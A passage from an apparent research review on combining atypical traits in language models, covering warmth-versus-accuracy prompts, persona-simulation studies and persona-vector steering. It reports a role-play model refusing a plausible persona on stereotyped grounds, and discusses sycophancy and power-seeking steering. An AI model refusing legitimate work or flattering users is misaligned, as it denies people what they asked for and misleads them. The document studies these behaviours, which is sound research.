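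| System prompt | GPT-4o mini: falsehoods | GPT-4o mini: medicine | GPT-4o mini: empathy | Llama 3.1 8B: falsehoods | Llama 3.1 8B: medicine | Llama 3.1 8B: empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 82.0% | 75.6% | 3.67 | 74.3% | 55.0% | 3.47 |
| Warmth only | 80.9% | 73.2% | 4.34 | 57.9% | 42.6% | 4.67 |
| Warm while accurate | 82.3% | 75.2% | 4.18 | 73.7% | 53.0% | 4.04 |
| Accuracy first | 85.3% | 76.6% | 3.79 | 79.9% | 58.6% | 3.78 |
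| Guardrailed warmth | 85.3% | 76.6% | 3.79 | 79.9% | 61.4% | 3.77 |

When prompted only for warmth, Llama lost 16 points on falsehoods and 12 on medicine. A prompt that put accuracy first prevented these losses, but it raised empathy only about a sixth as much as the warmth-only prompt did for GPT-4o mini, and a quarter as much for Llama. The models may simply have followed the prompt, which ranked the two traits and asked for only brief acknowledgement of feelings, so this result does not necessarily show that one trait dominates the other.

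The "warm while accurate" prompt doesn't rank the traits, so it is closer to "A but also B". It produced about three quarters of the gain in empathy for GPT-4o mini and almost half for Llama. Accuracy on these two tests stayed within two points of the scores under the minimal prompt, although GPT-4o mini lost almost four points on mathematics. For this pair of traits, simply asking for both worked fairly well, even in small models.

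None of these figures measures whether a single answer is both accurate and empathetic, because the accuracy and empathy scores come from different questions. A model could score well on both by giving correct but cold answers about medicine and warm but vague ones in counselling. Shi and colleagues also built EMOFACT, a test that adds an emotional sentence to factual questions. It would suit a joint measure, but it scores answers only for accuracy, so a curt correct reply gets full marks.

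Their preferred remedy, training a model to adapt its tone to the subject, has a similar limitation. The model learns to be direct about mathematics, firm about mistaken beliefs and warm about personal troubles. Asch and Zukier's participants did the same when they imagined someone as brilliant in intellectual matters and foolish in practical ones. This avoids the conflict when one tone suits the whole message, but many messages need two. For example, a frightened patient with a false belief about a drug needs warmth and correction in the same answer.

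Models can write answers that are both correct and empathetic when they don't have to work out the facts at the same time. To test their measures of empathy, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answers to factual questions and had it write an empathetic and an unempathetic version of each. People generally rated the empathetic versions higher. A system could therefore work out the answer first and adjust the tone afterwards, though changing the tone might still soften a correction.

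People may rate a correction as less warm even when a model words it as kindly as possible. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated responses at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic, and found the critical ones least warm. Warmth ratings kept rising with agreement only in conversations about conflicts in personal relationships. Some of the trade-off between warmth and criticism may therefore come from how people perceive disagreement.

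## Simulated populations with unusual trait combinations

Some researchers and companies now use language models in place of survey respondents and product testers. They describe many invented people, have a model answer as each one, and analyse the answers as if real people had given them. Such a population should include liberal hawks, and they should answer differently from other liberals. Checking one persona at a time can miss a failure, because each answer may look reasonable even when a thousand different personas give nearly the same one.

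### 1,144 invented people

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this loss of differences persona collapse. They built personas from 26 attributes, such as age, occupation, hobbies and medical history. Five of these were the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), each set to low, neutral or high. From 2,000 random combinations they removed 856 that were incomplete or inconsistent, such as a five-year-old accountant. They deliberately kept unusual but possible personas, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant.

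Eight models, mostly small open ones, played all 1,144 personas. They filled in a 44-question personality test, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote self-introductions. The researchers also had answers to the personality test from 2,058 Americans.

A person's 44 answers can be treated as a point in space, with people who answer alike close together. Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person nearby. Complexity is roughly the number of independent ways in which neighbours differ. If the simulated people all lay along one long, winding line, the line could pass close to nearly every real person, giving high coverage. Their complexity would still be about one, because neighbours would differ only in how far along the line they were.

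| | Coverage | Complexity | Correlation with assigned traits | Gap between high and low groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
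| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model came close to people on both measures. MiniMax-M2-Her had the most complex answers, but almost none of them resembled a real person's, and they had little to do with the assigned traits. Adding personas barely helped. The human coverage of 1.00 comes from comparing people with themselves, so a fresh sample of people would score somewhat lower.

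Part of the clustering may come from the design. Five traits with three levels each allow only 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the test measures those same five traits. A model that followed the assigned levels and ignored the other 21 attributes would produce at most 243 clusters, while real people vary continuously.

The moral dilemmas have a similar problem. A persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers, but this may be because the prompt told the model to judge as an impartial observer.

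Extra training for role play did not restore the variety. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on characters from books, had a coverage of 0.16, compared with 0.47 for the original model. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle answer to 84% of the personality questions.

### Following a trait too closely

The models that followed the assigned traits best also exaggerated them most. Qwen3-32B's rank correlation of 0.94 means its personas' scores almost always followed the assigned order. If the low, neutral and high groups were equally large and scores varied within each, 0.94 would be about the highest value possible.

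The last column of the table gives the difference between the high and low groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For Qwen3-32B, this was 13.7. Scores run from 1 to 5, so the averages can differ by at most 4 points, and the standard deviation within a group was typically at most about 0.3 points (4/13.7). The highly neurotic personas therefore all had nearly the same neuroticism score, whatever else their descriptions contained.

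Xiao and colleagues compare this with psychology, where a gap of 2 counts as huge. That standard is too strict, because it comes from comparisons between groups such as men and women, not between people selected for being high or low on the trait. For a normally distributed trait, the gap between the top and bottom thirds of people is about 4.1. By this standard, Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B look ordinary, but Qwen3-32B still exaggerates more than threefold. The link between following traits and exaggerating them is also partly arithmetic, since a wider gap between the groups tends to raise both measures.

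A comparison with real opinions also found exaggeration, but only for some traits. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) had eight models estimate how 1,000 people with a given background would answer questions from 15 Pew surveys. On a question about worry over paying bills, 22% of real people with incomes of $100,000 or more would have to change their answers to match the general population, compared with 55% of GPT-4o mini's simulated high earners.

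Averaged over all the surveys, GPT-4o mini nearly doubled the effect of political party (from 7.1% to 13.0%) and of gender (from 3.9% to 7.4%). The effects of race and religion, which were the largest in real people's answers, stayed close to their real size. If a model exaggerates "liberal" in this way, then when it is asked to simulate a liberal hawk, it starts from a liberal whose opinions are less hawkish than those of most real liberals.

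### The accountant a model refused to play

On average, 89% of the self-introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 57% mentioned politics, 30% age and 23% social class. Leaving out an attribute can make an unusual persona look ordinary. If the text leaves out class, for example, an upper-class electrician reads like any other electrician.

These figures come from keyword searches, which miss class when a text only hints at it through a neighbourhood or a job. The search for men includes "he" followed by a space, which also matches the end of "the", so the figure for gender is probably too high unless the program checked for whole words.

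In some cases, a model refused to play the persona at all. HER-32B, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for role play, rejected an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness as contradictory. The missing education is a reasonable ground for rejection because accountants normally need some schooling, and stricter screening might have removed this profile. But the response also said the personality suggested emotional volatility that might not suit a stable accounting career, which is a stereotype, since neurotic and disagreeable accountants exist.

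Both objections appeared in the same reply, so we can't tell whether the personality alone would have led to a refusal. Giving the model the same persona with an accounting degree would settle this. Xiao and colleagues don't report how often such refusals occurred. HER-32B also refused some personas with an intellectual disability, but it cited policies against demeaning portrayals rather than improbability.

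### Adding attributes can make personas more alike

If a model drops some of the attributes it is given, its personas should be less distinct than their descriptions, and a study of models' internal states found something similar. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style, and a background. Each persona answered the same questions about matters such as advertising and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations during the answers and measured how far apart the personas were.

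| | Age and gender only | With all three additions | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B, tuned | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen 72B, tuned | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, tuned | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |

If each attribute had added its own effect, the distances should have grown. Longer prompts don't explain the decrease, because 15-token and 2,050-token descriptions of the same attributes gave similar distances. Rewording the descriptions also made little difference. The decrease fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a statement about a person loses most of its effect inside a full profile.

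Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes the collapse worse. The tuned models did lose a larger percentage of the distance between personas as attributes were added, but this was because they had separated the simple personas so well. The distances for full personas don't support the conclusion, since with all the attributes included, the tuned models kept personas about as far apart as the base models did, or slightly further.

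*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detail made simulated people with similar personalities easier to tell apart, but helped very little with people who were already very different. Both results can hold because two personas can be close together and still easy to distinguish if each one's answers vary little.

Some combinations were less prone to the collapse. For the large Qwen model, combining gender with political identity was stable, meaning that the personas stayed distinct and their answers closer to people's, but combining political identity with religion was not. Ten personas built from stable combinations were 15.8 apart on average, compared with 5.9 for ten built from unstable ones.

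The study sorted combinations of attributes rather than specific values, so it doesn't show that the unstable combinations are the ones whose traits clash. For example, "political identity and religion" includes both the devout conservative and the devout liberal, who is less typical in the United States. The researchers also found the stable combinations by searching for ones that performed well, so some of the difference between stable and unstable combinations may come from that selection.

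### Unusual people who never get invented

In these studies, people chose the attributes. When a model invents the personas itself, unusual combinations may be missing from the start. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Generators* that simply asking for diverse personas produced personas clustered around stereotypical responses, with few extreme or unusual combinations. Typicality bias would lead to this result, but the study didn't test for the cause.

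They had another model repeatedly rewrite the program that generates the personas and kept the versions whose personas gave the most varied answers. One of the starting programs picked each persona's position on every trait almost at random before asking a model to describe a person with those positions. This order matters because a model that chooses the second trait after writing the first tends to choose one that goes with it.

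The best program's personas covered 63% of the range of 1,000 real people's answers to a Big Five test. Personas from a program that Claude Opus 4.6 designed for diversity covered 54%, and a published set based on American population statistics covered 51%. Of the best program's personas, 98% fell within the range of human answers, so the gain didn't come from absurd personas. Three judge models rated between 93% and 99% of its personas realistic. The personas they rejected included a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge-fund manager. Such a person is unlikely but could exist, so the judges may share some of the bias.

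Better coverage could come from unusual combinations of traits or from more extreme values of single traits, and the published scores don't separate the two. But the researchers measured variety in the personas' answers rather than their descriptions, so Gemma 3 27B, the model that played the personas, was able to give more varied answers than it had with ordinary persona prompts.

The opposite problem is a single trait that determines all the others. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models 826 personality questionnaires that GPT-4o had filled in, and asked for a person to match each one. They then changed the answers to give everyone the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait in Hans Eysenck's theory of personality that covers coldness, impulsiveness and disregard for rules.

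| Share of GPT-4o's personas | Original answers | Highest psychoticism |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | 29.2% | 88.8% |
| LGBTQ+ | 29.9% | 94.1% |
| Politically progressive | 34.6% | 97.7% |
| Conservative | 0.1% | 0% |
| Christian | 12.9% | 0% |

GPT-4o produced no conservatives or Christians among the 4,130 personas with the highest score. No human sample with the same scores exists to show the correct shares, but people who disregard rules surely include some of both. The associations also differ between models. GPT-3.5 made fewer than 1% of its personas non-binary with either set of answers, although its share of political centrists fell from 75% to 18% between the two.

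### Values and assumptions that come as a set

Associations between traits are not always errors, because traits that go together in people should also go together in a simulated population. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested whether they do, using Schwartz's circle of values. Six models each answered a questionnaire on 19 values, 300 times per prompt, with several different prompts. The researchers then mapped the values, placing those that rise and fall together close to each other, and compared this map with one based on 53,472 people.

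The maps fitted badly when the models were given only the questionnaire, with scores between 0.42 and 0.92 on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. The fit was much better, between 0.10 and 0.23, when the prompt named one value to emphasise, such as protecting nature. Scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.75 when the prompt instead gave an age, gender, occupation and hobby.

When a prompt named one value, the models also gave high scores to its neighbours on the circle and low scores to the values opposite, although the prompt mentioned neither. This makes the simulated population realistic on average, but it works against an atypical pair such as power and universalism, because asking for either value also implies a low score for the other. Rozen and colleagues named only one value at a time, so they didn't test whether explicitly asking for the second value can overcome this. The maps also don't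 show whether any of the 300 simulated people rated two opposed values highly, as a small number of real people do.

Models also fill in unstated traits of real users, but *The Personalization Mirage* found that they do so less for users who defy stereotypes than for those who fit them. One user profile that defied stereotypes was a kindergarten teacher who knits, lifts weights and listens to death metal. The model's only information was that he had taught a child to tie their shoes, knitted his girlfriend a scarf and lifted 500 pounds.

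For the benchmark's neutral users, 43.9% of the models' claims were unsupported, almost the same as the 44.8% for stereotypical users, so only the counter-stereotypical group stands out. Perhaps the models made fewer unsupported claims about this group because no stereotype fits someone like a weightlifter who knits. But the three known facts differed from user to user, and some may have given the models more to write about. The judge also counted any claim without evidence as unsupported, even if it was true of the user.

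A model may keep an assumption it made earlier in a conversation. In a small trial with two users over eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in its notes on one user in the second round. The entry remained after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The model's instructions were to delete an entry only if a new message directly contradicted it, which encouraged it to keep such guesses.

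### Are atypical pairs any harder?

A simulated population can lose variety even if models have no special difficulty with atypical pairs, because a model that ignored most of every description would lose the details of typical people too. Xiao and colleagues kept unusual personas in their set but didn't score them separately from ordinary ones.

The missing comparison would use two groups of personas, matched on how many attributes each persona has and how common such people are in the population. The traits would make each other more likely in one group and less likely in the other. Researchers would compare each group's answers with those of real people who fit the descriptions.

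Rennard and Xypolopoulos come closest to testing how models handle unusual trait combinations. They compared simulated answers with those of every Pew subgroup of at least 20 people, defined by up to three features such as race, religion and party. Suppose Republicans are 20 points more likely than average to agree with a statement, and Black Americans are 15 points less likely. If the effects add up, Black Republicans should be 5 points more likely to agree. A model that used only party or only race would give +20 or −15, respectively.

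In real subgroups, the two effects were nearly additive. Their sum predicted answers better than either effect alone in 44% of cases, compared with the 49% expected for a perfectly additive group after accounting for sampling noise. For GPT-4o mini, the sum was the better predictor in only 9% of cases, compared with 30% expected under perfect addition. In a related test on the models' errors, all eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, relied mostly on one feature. Telling GPT-4o mini to combine both identities, or to reason step by step, changed nothing.

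This looks like dominance, but which feature the models kept hardly depended on which mattered more to real people. They kept the more important feature 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% to 52% expected by chance. They dropped race and religion most consistently.

The failure was equally common for typical and atypical profiles, but only after correcting for group size. Atypical groups tend to be small, so the survey measured them less precisely, and this alone can make a model seem worse at simulating them.

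Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models did worse when a label clashed with a stance. The two results are compatible. Suppose a model ignores one of the two traits equally often for every pair. When it ignores the stance and writes only as a liberal, the column will probably support a smaller army, because most liberals do. That fits "a liberal who wants a smaller army" but not "a liberal who wants a larger army". The model would then score worse on atypical pairs even though it is no worse at combining them.

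## Combining two traits inside the model's activations

When a model asked to write as a liberal hawk writes as an ordinary liberal, the word "liberal" may have outweighed the rest of the prompt. Researchers with access to a model's weights can produce a trait without naming it, by changing the model's activations as it writes. If two traits still interfere when produced this way, the prompt's wording can't be the only cause.

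### How persona vectors work

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activation, which the later layers read and modify. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these lists that raises or lowers a trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, instruct a model to show a trait, such as sarcasm, while it answers a set of questions, and then instruct it to avoid the trait. They average the activations at one layer over each set of answers and subtract:

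persona vector = mean activation on answers with the trait − mean activation on answers without it

To steer the model, researchers multiply this vector by a steering strength and add the result to every token's activation at that layer. At strength 1, the shift equals the average difference between the two sets of answers. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps 240 traits with vectors of this kind, including "speculative", "dramatic" and "acerbic".

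To steer a model toward two traits, researchers can add both traits' vectors to its activations. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Trait A has the vector (1, 0) and trait B has the vector (−0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Their inner product, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, is 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6. For vectors of length 1, the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

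The sum of the two vectors is (0.4, 0.8). It reaches only 0.4 in A's direction, and also only 0.4 in B's (0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8). Each trait therefore gets 40% of the push it would get alone:

| Inner product | Push toward each trait | Length of the combined shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |

Stronger steering can make up for partial cancellation. Multiplying both vectors by 2.5 makes their sum (1, 2), a full push toward each trait. But this shift has a length of 2.24, compared with 1.41 for orthogonal traits. The model is more likely to write nonsense the further its activations move from their usual range.

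### All pairs of 19 traits

Zeng and colleagues first steered Qwen3-8B, a small open model, toward each of 53 traits separately, and used another open model, gpt-oss-20b, to score each trait from 0 to 100. They call a trait "natural" if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points. Twenty-four traits qualified, including all nine related to carrying out tasks, such as being goal-oriented. Another 28 were "steerable", meaning that they started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. Exaggeration and rudeness rose most, by about 42 and 41 points.

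They then tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, such as angry, humorous and conscientious. They added both vectors at the same layer, each at strength 2.5, the highest they used. For each trait, they compared its score in the pair with its highest score when steered alone:

| Outcome | Definition | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Both traits score at least 50, and neither loses more than 20 points | 64 |
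| Dominant | One trait scores at least 50, and the other loses more than 20 points | 67 |
| Destructive | Both traits lose more than 20 points | 40 |

Only three of the 19 traits were defaults. Whether a pair included one made a large difference:

| | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits are defaults (3 pairs) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One trait is a default (48 pairs) | 26 | 22 | 0 |
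| Neither trait is a default (120 pairs) | 35 | 45 | 40 |

None of the 51 pairs with a default trait were destructive, though about 17 would have been if they had collapsed as often as the other pairs. Zeng and colleagues describe the default trait as an anchor, since at worst the model loses the other trait. However, each of the 51 pairs includes one of the same three default traits, so they are not independent cases. A simpler explanation is that a default trait hardly needs its vector because the unsteered model already shows the trait. Steering toward a mixed pair would then be much like steering toward one trait. Repeating the test without the default trait's vector would show whether that vector contributes anything.

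The definitions also leave some doubt about the totals. A pair whose scores both fall from 90 to 60 counts as both dominant and destructive. A constructive pair must score at least 50 on each trait, so its two scores should add up to at least 100. The average sum for the 64 constructive pairs is 106, but the three pairs of defaults average 172 and the other 61 average only 103. Either nearly all of those 61 barely qualified, or some were counted although one trait scored below 50. A "constructive" pair may therefore be one in which steering toward both traits did little damage, but the model did not express both strongly.

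Destructive pairs had the highest average cosine between their vectors, 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones. This is the most surprising result, because opposed vectors weaken each other in the two-dimensional example, so opposed pairs should collapse most often. Evil and sarcastic collapsed, as did angry and evil, though these traits seem to go together.

Too much steering could explain this. With a cosine of 0.24 and vectors of equal length, adding both vectors steers each trait 1.24 times as strongly as its own vector would alone, so a strength of 2.5 becomes 3.1. When Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered another small model toward seeking power in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, the trait peaked at a strength of about 0.5 and declined at higher strengths. Zeng and colleagues don't report how coherent the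 paired texts were, so we can't tell whether the traits suppressed each other or the writing became incoherent. But the constructive pairs were also steered past 2.5 on average, so too much steering can't be the whole explanation.

### A theorem about opposed traits

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical account of when two persona vectors combine. They start from an activation, add the full vector for trait A, and then add λ times the vector for trait B. The number λ can take any value. They make three main assumptions:

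- Each vector, added alone at full strength, brings its own trait close to the maximum score.
- A small shift changes a trait's score in proportion to how far it goes in that trait's direction, apart from a small error, and a further push never makes the score worse.
- Adapting the model to a trait mainly amplifies the part of the activation that already lies in the trait's direction.

When A's vector is added to λ times B's vector, the push toward each trait depends on α, the inner product of the two vectors after each is scaled to length 1. If the original vectors are equally long, the push toward A is 1 + λα and the push toward B is λ + α. For orthogonal traits, α is 0, so setting λ to 1 gives both a full push. If α is 0.6, a λ of 0.4 is enough for a full push toward B, because A's vector already provides the other 0.6.

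When the traits are opposed, any positive λ weakens the push toward A, but without a positive λ the model moves away from B. If α is −0.6, for example, B gets a full push only when λ reaches 1.6, which reduces the push toward A to 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. According to the theorem, when α is negative, at least one trait must fall short by a fixed amount whatever λ is, which Ma and colleagues call an inherent trade-off.

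This conclusion is stronger than the assumptions support. Suppose 90% of a full push is enough for a near-maximum score, which the assumptions allow. If α is −0.05 and λ is 1, each trait gets 95% of a full push, so both score near the maximum. The trade-off also depends on keeping A's vector at its original strength. As the earlier example showed, increasing both vectors gives each trait a full push for any α above −1, provided the model still responds in proportion to such a large shift. Combining traits with opposed vectors therefore requires a larger shift, and is impossible only when the vectors are exact opposites or the required shift is too large for the model to write coherently.

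Ma and colleagues used persona vectors to measure personality, and checked whether the scores stayed stable when the questions or role-play instructions changed. For Qwen2.5-7B's extraversion, the standard deviation across ten sets of questions was 2.5 points with their method and 15.3 when a judge model scored the answers directly. This supports using the vectors to measure personality, but the experiments didn't add two vectors together, so the theorem's claim about opposed traits remains untested.

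### Adding personality traits

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, did add vectors. They computed ten for Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of the Big Five traits. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both traits, and subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept the model outgoing but made it less agreeable. In another test, they added "inventive" and "nervous" at strength 1 and also scored carelessness, which they hadn't requested:

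| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The effects added up almost exactly, including the side effect on carelessness (0.7 + 7.7 points). This pair would fit none of the three outcomes Zeng and colleagues define, because nervousness stays below 50 but drops by less than a point. The lower steering strength may be one reason the effects added up so closely, but the model and the traits also differed.

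Some of Feng and colleagues' trait vectors are far from orthogonal, although they call the vectors "approximately orthogonal". Calm and careless have a cosine of −0.714, calm and dependable 0.751, and outgoing and careless 0.635. They attribute these angles to associations and stereotypes in the training text, such as calm people being reliable. If they are right, traits that seldom occur together in text should tend to have opposed vectors, and the angle could serve as a rough measure of anticorrelation. But Feng and colleagues didn't count how often the traits occur together, and they report no test that adds two strongly opposed vectors.

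Even if the angles reflect the training text, they may predict behaviour poorly. The "nervous" and "careless" vectors have a cosine of 0.601, so if they are equally long, the "nervous" vector moves the activations 60% as far toward carelessness as the "careless" vector does. But the "nervous" vector raised carelessness by only 7.7 points, while the "careless" vector raised it by 81. Perhaps carelessness appears only when the activations move nearly as far as the "careless" vector moves them. If not, the later layers must respond to something besides the direction measured at this layer.

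Calm and careless would make a better test of opposed traits. The unsteered model already scores 96 for calm and 3 for careless, so this pair also combines a default trait with a non-default one. Zeng and colleagues' result suggests that at least one of the two traits would still appear. If the partial cancellation in the two-dimensional example also happens in real models, "careless" should get only about 29% of its usual push.

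### Reducing the interference

*ORBIT* (2026) cites an earlier study that found simply adding vectors "largely unsuccessful" for several attributes at once, and reviews the alternatives. Some methods learn which tokens each vector should affect, while others separate what the traits share from what is specific to each one.

Sequential adaptive steering accounts for how a vector added at one layer changes the activations at later layers. Researchers usually find vectors from unsteered activations. But if an earlier layer has been steered toward extraversion, the later layer receives different activations from those used to find its vector. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, therefore find the vectors one after another. They train a classifier to distinguish, say, neurotic from calm text by its activations,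 and use the classifier's weights as the vector. Its training examples include activations already shifted by the earlier vectors at random strengths. Signs of neuroticism that change with extraversion become unreliable, so the classifier relies on others, and the two vectors end up closer to orthogonal.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 8B with one target personality, which was extraverted, neurotic and disagreeable. GPT-4 rated the traits from 1 to 5. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how improbable a text is, and high values suggest the writing is breaking down.

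| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors found independently | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential adaptive steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| The same, at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The method moved all three traits much further than independent vectors did, and damaged the text less. Hoppe and colleagues conclude that interference is the main obstacle. But in the last row, the traits hardly moved when the vectors acted at random layers, even with the sequential training, so choosing the right layers seems to matter at least as much. The independent vectors also acted one after another at successive layers, so their failure is weak evidence about adding two vectors at the same layer, as Zeng and colleagues did.

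The target personality, extraverted and neurotic, is mildly atypical because extraverts tend to be less neurotic than other people. But the model answered 44 separate questionnaire statements in under 15 words each, and each statement measures only one trait. The model could therefore have shown extraversion in some answers and neuroticism in others without combining them in any single answer.

Making the vectors orthogonal may also change the traits. If neurotic people in the training examples are often withdrawn, a neuroticism vector made orthogonal to the extraversion vector will leave out the withdrawal. This works for portraying an anxious extravert, but for other pairs the method may remove what makes a trait recognisable.

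### Warm but not sycophantic

Ogasawara and colleagues come closest to testing an atypical pair. They wanted a model to be warm without being sycophantic, which is difficult because the two traits have similar vectors, so raising one and lowering the other means adding vectors that point in roughly opposite directions. Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about subtraction, which implies that suppressing one trait while keeping another is easy when their vectors are orthogonal or opposed and gets harder as the vectors become more aligned.

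In this test, the model chose between two answers to each question. The percentages show how often it preferred the sycophantic or the warm one:

| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, by simple addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, by the new method | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Reducing sycophancy lowered the model's warmth by 35 points. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute the low warmth under both vectors to interference between them, but adding the vectors' separate effects predicts the combined score almost exactly (61.5 − 35.0 + 4.5 = 31.0, compared with an actual 30.0). The warmth vector is too weak to offset the sycophancy vector's large side effect on warmth.

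The new method describes each activation by its position on a warmth axis and a sycophancy axis, then sets both positions to the desired values. It still adds a combination of the two original vectors, but how much of each it adds depends on where the activation already is. This recovered 16.5 of the 35 points, so the model remained less warm than it was before steering.

The researchers also plotted the example texts they had used to find the vectors. Almost none of them fell in the area for warm texts without sycophancy, although the researchers had designed each text to show or avoid only one of the traits. A vector computed from such examples can't easily separate the two traits. Writing examples that are both warm and critical might therefore help more than adjusting the vectors afterwards.

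### From vectors back to instructions

These experiments support only limited conclusions about a prompt that asks for "A but also B". Zeng and colleagues tested every pair of their 19 traits instead of selecting pairs that rarely occur together, though some pairs, such as sombre and humorous, clearly clash. They ran the pairs on a single model with 8 billion parameters. Default traits also vary between models. Among the general traits, gpt-oss-20b had seven defaults and Qwen3-8B had three, so a default trait in one model might prevent the collapse of a pair that collapses in another.

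Two vectors at strength 2.5 can also push activations well outside the model's normal range, whereas an instruction usually keeps them within it. The 40 collapses are therefore weak evidence that a prompt for the same traits would fail. The dominance of one trait over the other seems more likely to carry over to prompting, since one part of a combination also tends to outweigh the other in people's concepts and in prompted models.

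Adding vectors also discards information that a prompt contains. A + B equals B + A, so vectors added at one layer can't reflect which trait came first or which one followed "but". They also shift every token's activations in the same way, while a prompt can ask for liberal views on welfare and hawkish ones on defence. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) includes two personas with identical Big Five profiles but different descriptions, one of which mentions Machiavellianism. Both personas get the same vectors, but their prompts can produce different behaviour.

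Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that longer lists of attributes made personas' activations more alike, which suggests that prompts don't add up like vectors either. A more direct test would compare activations under four prompts: no persona, A, B, and "A but also B". Subtracting the no-persona activation from the other three would give each prompt's shift. Researchers could then find the two weights that bring the weighted sum of the A and B shifts closest to the shift for the combination.

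Suppose the shifts for A and B are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example, and the combined prompt produces a shift of (0.9, 0.1). The weights are then about 0.98 for A and 0.13 for B, so A dominates. Two weights near 1 would mean that the combined shift is roughly the sum of the separate shifts, and two small weights would mean that the model has weakened both traits.

Because each activation contains thousands of numbers, part of the combined shift will probably remain unexplained whatever weights are used. If this remainder is large and similar across questions, the combined prompt has added something that neither trait produces alone. This addition could be an invented explanation, such as an army childhood for the liberal hawk, or just a response to a strange request. Comparing it with the remainder for equally rare but compatible pairs would help distinguish these possibilities.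 Researchers would also need to compare the weights across passages to detect texts that alternate between the traits.
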